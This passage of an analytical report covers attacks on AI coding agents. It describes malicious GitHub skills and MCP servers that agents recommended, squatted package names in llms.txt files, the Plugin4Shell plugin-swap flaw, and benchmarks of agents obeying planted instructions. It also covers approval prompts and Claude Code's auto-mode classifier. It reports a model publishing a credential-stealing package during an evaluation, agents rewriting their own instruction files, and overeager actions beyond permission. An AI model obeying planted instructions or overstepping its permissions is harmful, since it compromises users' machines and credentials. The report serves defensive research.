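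Three days after Manifold's report, Cursor fixed the flaw that let commands run before the editor asked users whether they trusted the folder. It then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so users had no official notice that they needed to update.

Administrators can use Claude Code's centrally managed settings to stop projects from approving their own MCP servers, and Fogel describes a setting that blocks every hook except those the company has vetted. But Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that Adversa had not often seen such secure configurations and that the details are hard to understand, especially for people who rely on AI to write their code.

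## Malicious software that agents find for themselves

An attacker can publish something that looks useful and wait for someone's agent to find it. Unlike a fake recruiter, the attacker doesn't have to contact a developer and talk them into opening a project. In July 2026 Island, which sells a web browser for businesses, reported that criminals had put thousands of fake projects on GitHub. When its researchers asked Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT to find them a tool, all three returned malicious projects.

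### FakeGit: malware posing as skills and MCP servers

Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) calls the campaign FakeGit and counts about 7,600 malicious repositories from about 6,600 GitHub accounts. About 1,400 of the repositories had an AI theme, and more than 800 posed as skills or MCP servers. The criminals had been targeting developers with fake projects for years. Their creation of AI-themed repositories peaked in April 2026, at nearly 300 that month. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* says that earlier in the year another company, Straiker AI, was the first to notice fake MCP servers spreading the same malware.

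One of the fakes claimed to connect agents to Databricks, a platform for storing and analysing company data, and advertised 263 tools. Its README had a download button and instructions to unpack the file and run the application. The download contained a small launcher, a renamed program for running scripts, and a malicious script disguised as an icon file, but no Databricks software.

The script is part of the SmartLoader malware family. It sets itself to run again later, then installs StealC, a program that steals passwords and active login sessions. An intruder may be able to keep using a stolen session even after the victim changes their passwords. The fake server didn't need an agent to grant it access to company data, because running the download had already compromised the computer.

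### Borrowed and bought reputation

Most of FakeGit's credibility came from other people's work. One repository copied the name and description of a collection of Claude skills that had more than 67,000 stars, which GitHub users give to publicly endorse a project. The copy had 63 stars, enough to look established at a glance. Another account closely copied a real developer's profile and used a name that differed from the developer's by one character.

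The fakes also appeared more than 600 times in public directories of skills and MCP servers. Island couldn't tell whether the directories had found them automatically or someone had submitted them. Some directories reproduced the README, including the download link.

Attackers can also buy a reputation. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals abused GitHub, YouTube and VirusTotal to push crypto-stealing malware* (2026) describes a separate campaign in which Check Point found networks of accounts that supplied stars, reviews and downloads for malicious trading tools. Other attackers earn a reputation first. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, they published harmless copies of existing skills on skills.sh, a directory run by the web-hosting company Vercel, and added code to steal credentials once the copies had gathered installs.

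These tricks should work on an agent for much the same reason as on a person. The agent has to judge a project from its README, its owner's name, its star count and other pages that mention it, and an attacker can write or influence all of these. A copied README is as well written as the original. A directory listing may look like independent confirmation when it only repeats the attacker's text.

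Agents may give less weight to a repository's popularity than to how closely it matches the request. The repository that both Gemini and ChatGPT recommended to Island had only five stars.

### What Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT recommended

Island's researchers asked Claude Code to find a free "cinematic prompt" skill and give them installation instructions, but didn't supply a link. Claude Code searched the web, followed the results through a directory of MCP servers and GitHub, and opened two repositories, one harmless and one from FakeGit.

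Claude Code recommended the harmless repository but offered the malicious one as a usable alternative, and repeated its instructions to download a Windows program, run it and click past any security warning. In other runs, it looked at the malicious repository more closely, recognised its contents as suspicious and refused to recommend it.

The researchers asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free MCP server for the retailer Walmart. Gemini recommended a FakeGit repository first and described it as free and open source. ChatGPT listed the same repository among three options and called it the best place to start.

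Island doesn't say how many times it tested any of the three, so the results can't show how often Claude Code refused or whether it is safer than the others. The requests also closely matched the names of the malicious repositories. A developer who asked for a common tool with many well-known versions might never have seen a fake. The tests are good evidence that a model can reach these repositories by itself and pass on what it finds there, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens with ordinary requests.

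None of the models downloaded or ran the malware either. Island's term "AgentBaiting" covers cases where an agent finds a malicious project and passes its instructions to the user, and Island says FakeGit designed its AI lures to work this way. The instructions Claude Code repeated make that doubtful, because they involve a setup wizard and a warning to click past, which are meant for a person. A criminal writing for coding agents would more likely have supplied a command. FakeGit may have chosen AI as a subject because it was popular with developers, without intending agents to find the repositories.

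A person searching alone could certainly have fallen for FakeGit, since it had worked this way before agents did the searching.

### Downloads, infections and downloads by agents

Island counted more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories. The total could be higher, because thousands of others stored the malicious file where GitHub doesn't publish download counts. But the total is weak evidence of how often malicious skills and MCP servers were downloaded, because the three repositories whose counts Island gives were, judging by their names, a tool for reading web pages, a résumé reader and an image generator.

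Attackers can also fake download counts. In the case Check Point reported, one site recorded more than 44,000 downloads of the malicious tools, but about 37,460 seemed to come from Android devices, which couldn't run them. Check Point suspects that the attackers used a bank of Android devices to inflate the count. Nobody has shown that FakeGit did the same, but its 14 million downloads did not necessarily come from 14 million people.

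A download infects a computer only if someone unpacks and runs the file. Techzine's *Fake GitHub projects lure AI agents into malware* notes that not all of the downloads led to infections, and Island doesn't estimate how many computers the malware infected. Island also reports no case outside its own tests in which an agent's recommendation led to a download. FakeGit is a large malware campaign that agents can find, but its known victims may all have found it without an agent's help.

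### The llms.txt study: installs inside large companies

A study that involved no malware provides better evidence that agents install strangers' software on real companies' machines. Many websites now publish llms.txt, a plain-text guide to the site for AI models, which coding agents use to find software documentation.

Researchers at an Israeli startup then still operating in secret, including Alon Hertz, looked for such files on 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 files, and 120 of them, each on a different site, pointed to a software package or domain name that nobody had registered (account quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*). Anyone could have registered those names and chosen what an agent would get.

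TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists several innocent ways this can happen. For example, the company may have renamed or abandoned a package, or published documentation with a package name that an AI model made up.

The researchers registered a handful of the names and published test packages that contacted their server when run. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had contacted it. A few dozen more responses followed, from other Fortune 500 companies and from startups. The packages also recorded the chain of programs that had launched each installation, which showed that Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes had been involved.

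That record makes the study more informative than a download count, which would have included any automatic scanner that fetched the package. Scanners do run unfamiliar packages, as happened in an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet during a security evaluation. It had read setup instructions that named a nonexistent Python package, so it registered the name and published a package that stole credentials, believing it was still in a simulation. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, including a security company's scanner.

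Schneier's post doesn't show how many of the few dozen responses came from agents or whether a person approved any of the installations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nous Research did not respond to requests for comment before publication.

A filter for planted instructions would not have flagged these files, because the companies wrote them themselves and meant no harm. Checking for misspelled names wouldn't have helped either, since each package had exactly the name in the documentation. An agent could have noticed that a package was only days old, or that its owner had no connection with the company whose site recommended it.

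Hertz says that agents treat a vendor's documentation as true, and that the people supervising them don't question it either. A developer who copied the same command by hand would have installed the same package. But people seldom read llms.txt files, so a mistake there may reach mostly agents and go uncorrected for longer. Of the attacks that require someone to find the software, this one depends most on the reader being an agent.

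### TrojanPony: fake skills that still worked

On 26 November 2026, AIR, which sells a vetted marketplace for agent add-ons, reported a campaign it calls TrojanPony. An attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills since July, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). One of the copied skills, ponytail, gets an agent to write as little code as possible.

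The attacker kept the skills' normal functions, so users would not have become suspicious because of a broken tool. Each copy also contained a renamed but genuine, signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. When the updater started, it loaded a malicious file from the same folder, and that file installed a credential-stealing program called MopsStealer. Depending on the skill, this happened during installation or whenever the agent used the tool.

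Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* reports that five of the fake plugins reached GitHub's list of trending projects with 2,482 stars between them. AIR thinks the attacker very probably bought the stars. skills.sh listed a fake version of ponytail as having passed three security scanners. Trail of Bits had got past the same three scanners in June with simple techniques, so a pass was weak evidence of safety even before this campaign.

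AIR found 487 public repositories that still contained the malware, most of them copies of the attacker's own. Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) points out that this figure counts repositories, not infected computers or people. The figure also doesn't show whether an agent ever chose one of the fakes. The attack would have worked on a person browsing without an agent, and a place on the trending list is probably more useful for attracting people than agents.

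### Plugin4Shell: a reviewed plugin that changes afterwards

Careful companies review a plugin, which is a package of add-ons for an agent, and allow only the version they reviewed. They record that version's commit hash, a long string of characters that Git calculates from the contents. If the author later adds something malicious, the new version will have a different hash, so the agent should keep using the reviewed one.

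AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, describes a flaw that defeated this check in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the approved version from Git but never verified that Git had delivered it. In the first three, an attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could create a branch (a separate line of development) with the approved hash as its name. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* explains that if the attacker also made this the default branch, Git could deliver its contents instead of the approved version. Gemini CLI had a different fault with the same result.

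The attacker could be the plugin's author or someone who had taken over the author's repository. In earlier research, AIR built a skill that spread to more than 26,000 agents. It also found 925 skills in use whose repositories had been open to takeover or already taken from their maintainers. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the switch could reach an installed plugin without any action by the user the next time the marketplace approved a new version.

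AIR wrote working attacks for all four agents and reported the flaw to the vendors in June. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed it. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), Microsoft had not issued a fix for Copilot by mid-September, and Google had retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. GitHub replied that its site doesn't allow branches with such names. That protects plugins stored on GitHub, but Copilot also accepts plugins from other sites, some of which allow such names.

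AIR says no marketplace can fully close the gap, because the check is missing from the agent. It also says customers of its own marketplace were not affected, so it had something to gain from the publicity. But two vendors released patches, which is good confirmation that the flaw was real.

In this attack, the user may have picked a good plugin, but the program then fetches the wrong code. Neither a person nor a model is deceived about which plugin to choose. Searching alone would have made no difference to someone who installed the plugin in one of these agents.

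### What changes when the agent chooses

Attackers have long planted malware where people search for software, without having to message their victims. An agent now chooses the software for the user, who may see a short answer with a link but not the warning signs that might have made them hesitate, such as a repository with only five stars or a slightly wrong username.

The answer also comes from a source the user already relies on. Advice to ignore a Windows security warning is suspicious in a stranger's README, but it may sound like help with a routine nuisance when it comes from Claude Code.

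Trent describes a real intrusion that exploited this trust. In September 2026 the security company Mandiant reported that someone had hijacked an active session with an AI coding assistant at a software provider. The assistant recommended a malicious Python package, and installing it led to stolen credentials and a worm that spread to about 100 of the provider's internal repositories. The attacker controlled the session, so the assistant hadn't found the package through an ordinary search, but its recommendation was enough to get the package installed.

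An agent can also judge a project better than its user can. It can read every file in a repository in less time than most people would spend on the README, and Claude Code caught the malware this way in some of Island's runs. Nobody has published a comparison of how often agents and people pick a malicious project from the same search results, so it's unclear whether letting an agent do the search makes a developer less safe overall.

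Island suggests a simple rule that would help either of them, which is to reject any skill or MCP server that installs through a downloaded program. Real ones normally consist of readable source code. The rule would have excluded the FakeGit downloads, and a slightly wider version covering programs bundled with a skill would have excluded TrojanPony's. It would not have excluded the packages in the llms.txt study, which installed in the ordinary way.

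Island also recommends that companies keep a catalogue of reviewed tools and have agents choose only from it. This removes the open search that FakeGit depends on. However, the fake ponytail on skills.sh had passed the site's reviews, and Plugin4Shell could replace a tool after a sound review. To limit the damage, Island, like Datadog, advises trying anything unfamiliar first on a machine without credentials.

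## How often agents obey planted instructions: controlled experiments

Most of the attacks described so far come from demonstrations, which show that an attack can work but usually not how often. Several research groups have repeated attacks hundreds or thousands of times under fixed conditions. They report an attack success rate, the share of runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The rates range from zero to 100%, depending mostly on the model, what the attacker asks for and the job the user gave the agent.

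### Poisoned rule files in 2025

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the first large experiment, in *Your AI, My Shell*. They built AIShellJack, a program that automatically attacks coding agents and records the commands they run. They put the attack text in rule files, Cursor's equivalent of AGENTS.md, which developers often copy from public collections. They tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to their later article, the agents worked on five real codebases.

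The 314 attacks came from a public library of tests that security teams use to check whether their monitoring detects intruders. Each test pairs a command with a description of what it does. The researchers planted only the description, so the agent had to work out the command. They also removed words such as "steal" and "adversary" and presented each task as a required first step for debugging.

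Success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. A run counted as a success if the agent executed a command that matched the expected one, and some of those commands, such as one that only lists the environment variables, do little harm alone. The researchers had also let commands run automatically, so no user could refuse them. The numbers are now mainly of historical interest because the models and editors date from mid-2025.

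### Malicious issues and the model that reads them

Singh, Yang and Chen (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, tested what happens when an attacker writes the bug report that an agent has to resolve. They produced 696 malicious variants of six genuine issues from two Python projects, then gave each variant to six combinations of agent and model, always with the same request from the user. The agents took the unsafe action in 2,776 of the 4,176 runs (66.5%), according to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*.

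The rate varied greatly with what the issue asked for. Vaughan (2026), in a post also called *IssueTrojanBench*, reports these results:

| Action requested in the issue | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Install a disguised package | 96.6% |
| Weaken the agent's own settings or instruction files | 84.7% |
| Create a hidden script that runs again later | 59.8% |
| Start thousands of threads and overload the machine | 24.9% |

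The most successful request, to install a package, was also the most ordinary. An agent that fixes bugs often installs packages but rarely has a reason to start thousands of threads.

The choice of product made no measurable difference to how often agents obeyed planted instructions. The products' averages differed because they used different models. Those averages were 79.2% for Codex Desktop, 66.5% for Cursor and 41.1% for Claude Code. Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor's rate was 41.1% with Sonnet 4.6, the same as Claude Code's average, and 84.8% with GPT-5.3 Codex. The remaining model, GPT-5.4, had a rate of 73.6%. The average for all three models equals Cursor's 66.5%, and the average for the two OpenAI models equals Codex Desktop's 79.2%. Vaughan lists the pairings of agent and model differently, but only Hyrax's version fits these averages.

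Singh and colleagues found that, in the products as they ran them, nearly all the refusals came from the models rather than the programs around them. Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface*, points out that the researchers did not test the command-line version of Codex, whose default sandbox blocks network access. That sandbox would stop the agent from installing a package from an online registry even if the model tried to.

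The 4,176 runs are also closer to many repetitions of a few attacks than to thousands of separate ones, so they provide less evidence than 4,176 independent tests would. Variants of one attack seem to succeed or fail together, because the success rate barely changed when the researchers moved the malicious text, translated it, put it in capitals or shrank it to a tiny font.

### Refusing an instruction but leaving it in place

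In AIShellJack and IssueTrojanBench, the attack either worked during the task or failed. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, asked what happens to a planted instruction afterwards. The team, from the University of Washington, created a folder for a fictional software engineer, with instruction files, notes about preferences and a small library of algorithms. They planted one of three rules in it:

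- The main instruction file required every new Python file to include code that reads the engineer's private login key and prints it. The rule described this as licence auditing.
- A file of technical preferences called for an old version of a common package, one with known security flaws.
- A file about the assistant's general behaviour required it to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money.

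The researchers then gave Claude Code or Codex an ordinary task, such as adding a search algorithm to the library, and ran each combination ten times. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never wrote the key-reading code, while the weaker Haiku 4.5 wrote it in 80% of trials and GPT-5.2 in 30%. Overall, the models obeyed the instruction to install the old package much more often. Haiku installed it every time, Opus in nine trials out of ten and GPT-5.5 in eight. GPT-5.2 seemed to accept the instruction as legitimate but never ran the installation. GPT-5.5 recommended the credit card every time, and Opus never did.

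The two stronger models refused an openly dangerous rule but usually followed one that looked like routine project setup. Opus did not follow the routine-looking rule in only one trial, where it identified known flaws in the old version.

To see whether a rule lasted, the researchers ran three sessions in a row. The first and third had similar programming tasks, and the one between them had an unrelated request. These are the results for the key-reading rule:

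| Model | Wrote the code in the first session | Wrote the code in the third session | Rule still in the file at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Opus refused the rule every time but never removed it. A published response from the credit-card test, where the rule remained in 90% of trials, shows how this can happen. Opus told the user that the rule looked like a prompt injection, ignored it, recommended deleting it and asked for permission.

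Asking first is defensible, since an agent that deleted parts of its user's instructions whenever it became suspicious could do a lot of damage. But the next session may use a different model. Gadgil and colleagues give the example of a user who switches to a cheaper one near a usage limit. If that model were Haiku, it would probably follow the rule that Opus had refused. A refusal rate measured in a single session does not measure this risk.

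The two OpenAI models usually deleted the key-reading rule and wrote a new one that forbade such code. This protects later sessions, but it also means the agent is rewriting its own standing instructions. GPT-5.2 once did so in the attacker's favour, moving the instruction about the old package from the preferences file to AGENTS.md, which agents trust more.

The researchers think Haiku's rate rose from 60% to 100% because, by the third session, the library already contained a file with the key-reading code from Haiku's own earlier work, which made it less suspicious. These percentages are rough, though. Haiku's rate was 80% in the single-session test, which had the same set-up as the test that gave the 60% figure. With ten trials, a gap of 20 points can easily be chance.

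### Where the text is and how it is worded

IssueTrojanBench has the most direct comparison of places to hide malicious text. The researchers put the text in the issue itself, a comment on the issue, a PDF, a website, a comment in the source code or the hidden description of an image. The attacks had a success rate of 72.2% in each of the first five places and 16.7% in the image description, so the format may not matter much once an agent has read the text as part of its task.

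The experiment did not compare those places with tool output or an instruction file. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that researchers at the security company Tenet hijacked Claude Code, Cursor and Codex with a fake bug report in Sentry, a service that collects errors from running software. This shows that text from a connected service can hijack an agent, but not whether it works better than text in a README. *RepoGuardBench* covers READMEs, issues, code comments, test logs and rule files in one set of 2,340 runs. Its main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder models run locally, so it is a poor guide to current commercial agents.

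Evidence is mixed on whether agents protect their instruction files from outsiders. Gadgil and colleagues first tried to get agents to write malicious rules into their own files after reading outside content, but this did not easily succeed. In Singh and colleagues' IssueTrojanBench, agents that read malicious issues weakened their settings or instruction files in 84.7% of runs. The difference may come from the models or from the pretext, since in IssueTrojanBench the user had asked the agent to deal with the issue that contained the request. The IssueTrojanBench result is the stronger evidence, because Gadgil and colleagues describe their attempts only as an initial exploration and give no counts.

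*MemHarmBench* (2026) describes how an agent that keeps notes for itself may save a planted instruction in them and obey it in a new session, even if the web page or document that contained it is gone.

However, planting rules in an instruction file doesn't guarantee that an agent will obey them. For *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, researchers in Bochum planted rules in such files to try to make agents write insecure code. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, and the open-source agent OpenCode with two other models, on 36 tasks. The share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. Some rules presented removing safety checks as good engineering and others simply demanded it, but neither kind was reliably more effective. With so few tasks, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

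Other experiments do show an effect of wording, including the one by Qu and colleagues described earlier, in which only payloads hidden in documentation got past well-defended agents. These results are easier to reconcile if tone and content are considered separately. AIShellJack's text was bossy, with a mandatory first step, but it described the task neutrally and often succeeded. In *Bad Memory*, the credit-card rule was described in its own text as extremely important. Opus cited that phrase as one reason for suspicion, whereas GPT-5.5 followed the rule every time. Whether the requested action looks normal for the project probably matters more than how forcefully the request is worded.

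### The user's task

At the end of August 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Zhejiang University published an experiment that varied the user's request as well as the attack. They poisoned 20 real repositories with code that sent a secret to a test server, and counted a run as a success only if the server received the secret. Their main experiment had 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4, about 480 for each of four tasks:

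| User's request | Poisoned file | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | Configuration file | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | Test file | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | Test file | 8.6% |

The installation task used a different file, so its result isn't directly comparable with the others. In the other three tasks, the poisoned file was a test file, and the attack still succeeded about five times as often when the user asked the agent to run the tests as when the user asked for a bug fix. An agent that runs the whole test suite will usually run the poisoned file, while one that is fixing a single bug may run only a few tests or look at the code more selectively.

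Agents were also less suspicious of test files. Agents that had read the poisoned file raised an alarm in 35.7% of runs during installation but only 11.3% when running tests. In one repository, an agent that was setting up the project noticed a malicious installation hook and warned the user. When asked to get the tests to pass, the agent read the poisoned test file, said nothing and kept running the tests. Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents treat configuration as something to check and test files as something to run.

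This attack is closer to 0DIN's than to Forever's AGENTS.md, because the agent mostly ran planted code and did not have to obey a planted order, so warnings to the model may help less. When Zhu and colleagues added security rules to the agent's instructions, the agent raised more alarms, but often after the code had run, and the attack's success rate did not clearly fall.

Very short requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by about 29%. In one example, an agent was given only a five-word description of a missing feature. It ran two test commands, compared with six after a normal request, and never reached the poisoned test. Short requests are a weak defence because the agent avoided the attack by doing less work.

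#### Requests for an overview

None of these experiments measured how often an attack succeeds when the user asks for a plain overview of a project, as in Tracebit's attack on Gemini CLI. Zhu and colleagues tested only the four tasks in the table, and Singh and colleagues always asked the agent to work on an issue. Gadgil and colleagues did ask for "an overview of the py-graph project" between the two programming tasks, but they recorded whether the planted rule survived the sequence and did not score the agent's behaviour during the overview.

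The closest test is Ye and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, in which an agent summarised web pages and the attack's success depended heavily on the wording. Poisoned test files would probably rarely work on an agent asked for an overview, since it has no need to run them. An attack in a README would be more likely to work because the agent will almost certainly read it.

An attacker could also write text that works regardless of the user's request. *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most earlier attacks needed a particular kind of request to trigger them, and presents one designed to work with any. It is therefore unsafe to assume that asking for an overview is harmless, but nobody has measured the risk.

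### Newer models

The newest broad comparison is by Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Horse*. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese technology company Baidu, automated the process of hiding malicious code in real projects. Their system tried a disguise on a particular agent, learned from the failure if the agent noticed, and tried again. They then tested the 384 successful repositories on other agents and models. The success rates for some of the newer models were:

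| Model and agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 25.5% |
| GLM-5.3 in OpenClaw | 25.5% |
| Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex | 64.3% |

As in IssueTrojanBench, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent. Changing the model within one agent shifted the average rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while using the same model in a different agent shifted it by at most 9.1 points. GLM-5.3's rate was about half that of GLM-5.2, but the larger of two recent DeepSeek models did no better than the smaller one.

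The low rates for Claude models are also less reassuring than they look, because many of the attacks were originally designed for other agents. When the system could work directly against Claude Code with Opus 4.8, it eventually succeeded in 64.7% of cases. Across all four agents, the researchers needed 3,855 trials to produce 384 working repositories, or about ten trials for each. A single disguise will usually fail, but an attacker who can practise on the same agent in private can test many before using one.

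None of these experiments includes GPT-6 Astra, so there is no comparable rate for OpenAI's newer generation.

### What a low rate means over many exposures

A success rate of 1% sounds safe, but an agent may meet planted text more than once. Suppose that each exposure succeeds with probability p, independently of all the others. The agent resists one exposure with probability 1 − p and resists n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

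1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, the chance of resisting all 200 exposures is 0.99^200, or about 13%, which leaves an 87% chance of at least one success. With p at 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is about 18%. An exposure means a malicious text that reaches the agent, so most working sessions contain none. Two hundred exposures would be a lot for one developer but could be realistic for a company whose agents read public issues all day.

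The calculation is only an illustration, because real exposures aren't independent. A model tends to react to the same text in the same way. If one malicious text in 100 always works on a certain agent and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is still 1%. But if an attacker picks one of these texts at random and uses it 200 times, the chance of at least one success stays at 1%. It reaches 87% only if the attacker picks at random again each time.

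Earlier exposures can also affect the outcome of later ones. A successful attack may alter the agent's settings, making the next one more likely to succeed. But an earlier attack can also make a later one less likely to succeed. In *Bad Memory*, Opus installed the old package in 70% of trials when that test came before the one with the key-reading rule, but never when it came after. The researchers suggest that the more obvious attack had made the model suspicious. Outside the laboratory, attackers rewrite texts that fail and vendors update their models, so p keeps changing.

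### Why rates from different studies can't be ranked

Forever's planted AGENTS.md worked on Codex in more than 90% of attempts, and its CLAUDE.md worked on Claude Code in about 50%. An evaluation of Claude Code's auto mode recorded no successes in 720 attempts. Comparing these figures with the ones above is not a reliable way to tell which agent is safest.

One reason is that the success rate depends on which agent the attack was designed for. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, data-stealing repositories designed for Claude Code worked on the other three agents 78.6% of the time on average, while repositories designed for those agents worked on Claude Code only 32.3% of the time. The 384 repositories are also more dangerous than a random sample of attempts would be, because each had already succeeded against at least one agent.

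The tested models also go out of date quickly. Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench and Malicious Issue Requests*, notes that OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5.4 from Codex on 31 August 2026. Zhu and colleagues, who used GPT-5.4 in their main experiment, published their study just at that time. The 45.5% figure therefore describes a combination of model and agent that people could soon no longer choose. The finding that running tests is riskier than fixing bugs may well hold for later models, since it also held for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6.

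Researchers often switch off safeguards to run thousands of tests without a person present. Liu and colleagues let the editors run commands without asking, and Zhu and colleagues gave the agents permission to do everything by themselves. People use both settings in practice, but the resulting rates measure how often the agent goes along with an attack, not how often the attack would get past a user who reads approval prompts.

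The experiments also define "success" differently. For AIShellJack it meant running a matching command, and for Zhu and colleagues it meant that a secret had arrived at a server. In *Bad Memory* it could mean recommending a credit card or writing code that would print a key once someone ran it. In their main figures, Yang and colleagues count a project as a success if any of several attempts worked, while Singh and colleagues count every run. An agent that agrees to an attack but makes a mistake in the command might count as compromised in one experiment and safe in another.

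A low rate can even come from an ineffective agent. GPT-5.2 scored 0% on the old package because it failed to carry out an instruction it had accepted. *CodeIPI*, which plants malicious text in bug reports, code comments and READMEs, addresses this by scoring separately whether the agent resisted the attack, noticed it and fixed the bug. An agent that refused to do anything would get full marks for resistance but would fail on fixing the bug.

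## Approval prompts, automatic reviewers and sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex have three kinds of safeguard that may prevent harm even when an attack manipulates the model. They can require the user's approval before the agent acts, have a second model review the action instead, or run the agent's commands in a sandbox. Approval prompts and automatic reviewers help only if the user or the second model identifies the action as harmful. A sandbox applies the same restrictions to every command, harmful or not, so it also interferes with ordinary work.

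### Approval prompts

In manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. By default, Codex runs commands inside its sandbox and asks for approval only when the agent needs to go beyond it. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has dropped a stricter setting that asked before every change. Developers who relied on that setting now have to write rules for the commands they want to review before they run.

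People who answer dozens of prompts a day tend to stop reading them, which is usually called approval fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a 97% approval rate for Claude Code, which may be a sign of it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%.

Most prompts are about harmless commands that a careful reader would also approve, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. This shows that users are willing to say no to Claude, but they may reject a plan because they want the feature built differently, so the gap is weak evidence of how well they spot danger.

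A quarter of interactive sessions start in "bypass permissions" mode, which skips nearly all approval prompts. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated environments such as containers, and doesn't report how many of these sessions ran in one. Other users keep the prompts but write broad exceptions. By June 2026, 5% of active command-line users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed whole interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything.

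OpenAI has seen the same behaviour among its own staff. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". They argue that frequent prompts make people less safe because frustrated users turn the protection off.

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran a controlled study of whether people catch dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, and once in each session the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did nothing harmful.

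The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published counts also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a human check to auto mode would have raised the total only from 937 to 943. That is a small gain for interrupting everyone, at least with people as inattentive as these testers.

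Users also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the more obvious explanation for the users' decline, but part of it could be because people who click quickly see more prompts and so are overrepresented late in sessions.

The study has several limitations. The testers had no code or credentials of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and it was obviously dangerous. A real attacker would give a reason for running it, as 0DIN did with its setup notes, and that could make both people and auto mode perform worse. Anthropic also published the results to support a decision it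 had already made.

However, these limits cannot fully explain the gap. If real developers were three times as careful as the testers, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

The study measured only the share of harmful actions blocked, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A reviewer's usefulness also depends on how often it blocks harmless actions.

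### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode applies the user's own rules first. It then lets the agent read files and edit the project without review, and sends most other actions, including most shell commands, to a second model called the classifier. Rules that would let the agent run almost any code, such as the Python ones above, don't apply while auto mode is on.

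The classifier reviews any edit the agent tries to make to Claude Code's settings, the project's list of MCP servers or a terminal's start-up file, even if one of the user's rules allows it. This covers the kind of change requested in Forever's planted CLAUDE.md.

The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the second stage reasons about the same material and can overrule it. Anthropic's early tests show what this trade-off costs:

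| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |

An overeager action is one in which the agent tries to help but does more than the user allowed, such as deleting something that was in its way. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, of which about nine were missed, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

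The classifier receives the user's messages, the CLAUDE.md file and most of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the results of those calls and the agent's explanations, so text planted in a README can't reach the classifier directly, and a deceived agent can't argue for the attacker's command. A separate check scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an injection.

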